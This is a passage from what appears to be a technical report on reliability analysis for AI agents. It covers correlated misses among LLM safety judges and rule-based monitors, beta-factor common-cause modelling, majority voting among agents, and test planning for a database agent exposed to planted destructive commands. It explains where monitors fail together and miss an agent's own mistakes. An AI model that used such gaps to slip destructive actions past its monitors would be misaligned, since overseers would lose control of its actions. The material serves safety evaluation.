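| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Using a judge from another developer did not make the misses independent. Yang converts each pair's joint miss rate into the number of independent safeguards that would together miss as often. When referring an action to a human counted as a miss, any two of the four main judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent safeguards. Pairs that included a DeepSeek model were equivalent to about 1.3, and the rules combined with a judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

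A safeguard's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much protection it added. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any three of the judges already caught every action that the new rules caught. An analyst who multiplied the rule set's lower miss rate by the judges' miss rate would have reported an improvement that did not exist.

Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges', but had too few data to establish independence. On a collection of cloud and infrastructure tasks, the rules alone missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. On another team's collection, where every safeguard missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about halfway between the level expected under independence and complete overlap. The study also didn't test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, so it provides little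 evidence about the tree's attack branch.

Language models share errors on other tasks too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Asking three language models to estimate P(I) would therefore be a poor substitute for asking three experts.

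Repeated answers from one model are often even less independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. By the formula used earlier for repeated test runs, five answers are equivalent to between about 1.0 and 1.6 independent ones. Prompting for variety may not help. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not make a model's errors on competition mathematics less alike.

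Adding more voters cannot remove errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the error rate of a majority vote approaches a floor as the number of voters grows. In its statistical model, if each voter is wrong 10% of the time and a shared factor accounts for half of the variation, the majority will be wrong at least 3.5% of the time, no matter how many voters there are.

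Redundancy can still be worthwhile, even though redundant programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Of the programs the agents wrote, 48 passed an initial screening. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

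A majority vote among three of the programs nevertheless cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one, so assuming independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 100.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring this shortfall as the share of the expected reliability gain that voting actually delivers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that a vote among five programs delivered less than half of the gain expected under independence.

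### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The usual way to put it in a fault tree is the beta-factor model. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that also defeats its partner. For two components that each fail with probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

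The first term covers the shared cause and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. Here is the result for two monitors that each miss 3% of destructive commands:

| β | Both monitors miss | Reduction from adding the second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 33-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3% | None |

A small β makes a large difference because the second term is very small. Yang's two Claude judges correspond to a β of about 0.46, so adding a second judge of that kind would only halve the misses.

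The same idea can describe the agent and its monitor. Suppose a fraction β of the agent's destructive mistakes come from a misconception that the monitor shares, and the monitor never catches those. It misses the rest at its usual rate. For the agent's own mistakes, the chance of a miss is then:

β + (1 − β) × 0.058

With a β of 0.1, this is 15%, and the expected number of losses rises from 60 to about 150 a year. With a β of 0.46, the expected number of losses would be about 490 a year. The β of 0.46 is only an illustration, because it comes from two judges checking the same actions rather than from an agent and its monitor.

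To estimate β, the company needs cases where the agent failed and the monitor had a chance to catch the failure, and the 3,000 clean tasks included none.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Without an estimate of β, the company can still calculate limits that hold however two events are related:

- P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that is negative.
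- P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater.

For the database agent, data loss cannot be more common than destructive commands. If the monitor misses every destructive command that the agent wrongly issues, the same upper bounds give:

1,000,000 × (0.001 + 0.001 × 0.034) = about 1,000 losses a year

That is 17 times the earlier result of 60, and only the assumption about the monitor has changed. Dependence at the tree's OR gate has little effect on the total, which would fall by about 3% if attacks caused destructive commands only on tasks where the agent would have issued one anyway.

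Dependence can also have the opposite effect. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that agents in safety-critical settings need three layers of checks. The first checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules, the second checks that the surroundings are suitable, and the third controls the action as it happens. Because each layer covers a different danger, the system is safe only if all three work, so their failures feed an OR gate.

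If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that the system is safe is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. If each layer works 99% of the time, this lower bound is 97%. The actual probability is 97.03% if the layers fail independently and 99% if they always fail together. Bensalem and colleagues therefore say that an estimate based on independence is too pessimistic when several layers rely on one language model, because their failures are correlated.

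That conclusion does not apply to redundant safeguards. If any one of three monitors can stop a command and each fails 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million when their failures are independent, but 1% of the time when they always fail together. An analyst who assumed independence could underestimate the probability of joint failure by a factor of 10,000.

One of the paper's formulas is wrong as printed. It is meant to improve the lower bound on the chance of safety by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. If three layers fail only together, and do so 10% of the time, the formula gives a 100% chance of safety when the true chance is 90%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound.

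The paper's exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities: the chance that the first layer works, the chance that the second works given that the first did, and the chance that the third works given that both did. The layers therefore don't need to be independent. The tree's P(M) is conditional in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues add that the range for the whole system widens with each layer, because each layer's estimate has its own error.

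### A voting system with measured agents

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used interval estimates for language-model agents in a failure model of a whole system. They estimated each agent's failure probability with HIP-LLM, the method that shares evidence between classes of task, and combined the estimates in a Bayesian network. This network models how events depend on one another and replaces the fault tree here.

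The agent in their study reads a web page about a chemical substance and lists the official hazard statements on it. An answer fails unless the whole list is correct. They gave nine substances to three models ten times each, and 267 of the 270 calls were valid. In the voting system, a hazard statement goes on the final list if a majority of the models report it. The calculation counts a failure if the voter fails or at least two agents do:

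P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two agents fail)

Here v is the probability that the voter itself fails. However many agents the system has, its failure probability can't fall below v.

The table shows the ranges they calculated with v at 0.1% and no common cause. They assumed that 80% of substances in use would have two or more hazard statements.

| System | Failed runs | Failure probability, counting every run | Failure probability, counting each substance once |
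|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2% |

Voting was much better than either of the weaker models alone, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini. A less reliable voter would remove most of the benefit. With v at 5%, the calculated range for the vote becomes 8.3% to 10.8%, close to the range for Gemini alone.

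Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the fraction of the best agent's failures that came from a common cause, meaning one that defeated all three agents. They treated the remaining failures as independent. Raising that fraction from 0 to 1 increased the top of the range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This test is weaker than it looks because the best agent hardly ever failed, so few failures could be shared. The vote is most likely to fail when the two weaker agents fail together. If every Gemini failure had coincided with a Qwen failure, the vote would have failed about 8% of the time, which is above the range they calculated.

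The calculated and measured ranges overlap, which suggests that the failure model is not badly wrong. But both ranges come from the same runs, so this only checks consistency and doesn't test a prediction. If failures were independent, we would expect Gemini and Qwen to both fail in about three runs, but there were none. This is weak evidence that their failures are unrelated, because all seven Gemini failures came from one substance and the Qwen failures came from three others. With so few substances, there was a 57% chance that the two models would share no failed substance even if failures fell on substances at random.

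The vote failed only once, and the network did not include the cause. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a hazard statement. A company that uses voting should include the procedure for missing answers in its tree.

The researchers caution that ten runs on one substance are not ten independent demands. Their 267 calls carry as much information as between 9 and 267 independent ones, so the ranges in the third column are probably too narrow. In the last column, a substance counts as failed if the system failed on most of its runs. If one failed run is enough, the measured range for the vote becomes 11.6% to 40.1%. Under either rule, the ranges overlap too much to show whether voting is better or worse than the best agent.

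Even the wider ranges show only how the average estimate changes with the choice of prior. They don't include the uncertainty from having a small sample, so they aren't comparable with the 95% bounds on A, J and M. An analyst who uses both kinds of range in one tree should say so.

### Which further test would help most

The database agent's raw range of 0.006 to 0.6 depends on I. The bound of 60 depends mainly on A, because 3,000 clean tasks cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The gap between 60 and 1,000 depends on whether the monitor catches the agent's own mistakes as well as it catches planted commands.

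The next table shows how further evidence would change the last two results, with everything else at its upper bound.

| Further evidence | Losses a year if the monitor's bound applies | Losses a year if the monitor misses everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1,030 |
| 27,000 more clean tasks for A | 8 | 134 |
| 1,800 more planted commands, with 3% missed again | 38 | 1,030 |
| 4,500 more attacks, with 2% obeyed again | 59 | 1,020 |
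| Proof that at most 1 task in 100,000 is attacked | 58 | 1,000 |

Running 27,000 more clean tasks for A would reduce both results about eightfold and cost $2,700 at ten cents a run. Better information about I would narrow the raw range but hardly affect either bound. The order of priority would change as the evidence grew. After 30,000 clean tasks, attacks would account for a quarter of the remaining risk instead of 3%, so tests of J and information about I would become more useful.

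To find out whether the monitor catches the agent's own mistakes, the company needs to test it on destructive commands that the agent wrote itself, not on more planted ones. It could look for such commands by running more of the tickets most likely to cause mistakes, such as bulk changes during database time-outs. If the monitor caught 20 independent examples out of 20, the upper bound on its miss rate for these commands would be 14%. Using that figure for both branches would reduce the worst case from about 1,000 losses a year to about 140. This assumes that the 20 commands resemble the mistakes the agent would make in ordinary use.

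The 27,000 extra tasks might also produce some of these commands. If P(A) is 1 in 10,000, the company should expect two or three failures and has a 7% chance of seeing none. Failures would raise the estimate of A, but they would also give the company real mistakes to test the monitor on. If all the tasks were clean, the company would still be far from showing that the agent causes at most 0.1 losses a year. That would take about 1.7 million clean tasks, even with no attacks and the monitor's miss rate at 5.8%.
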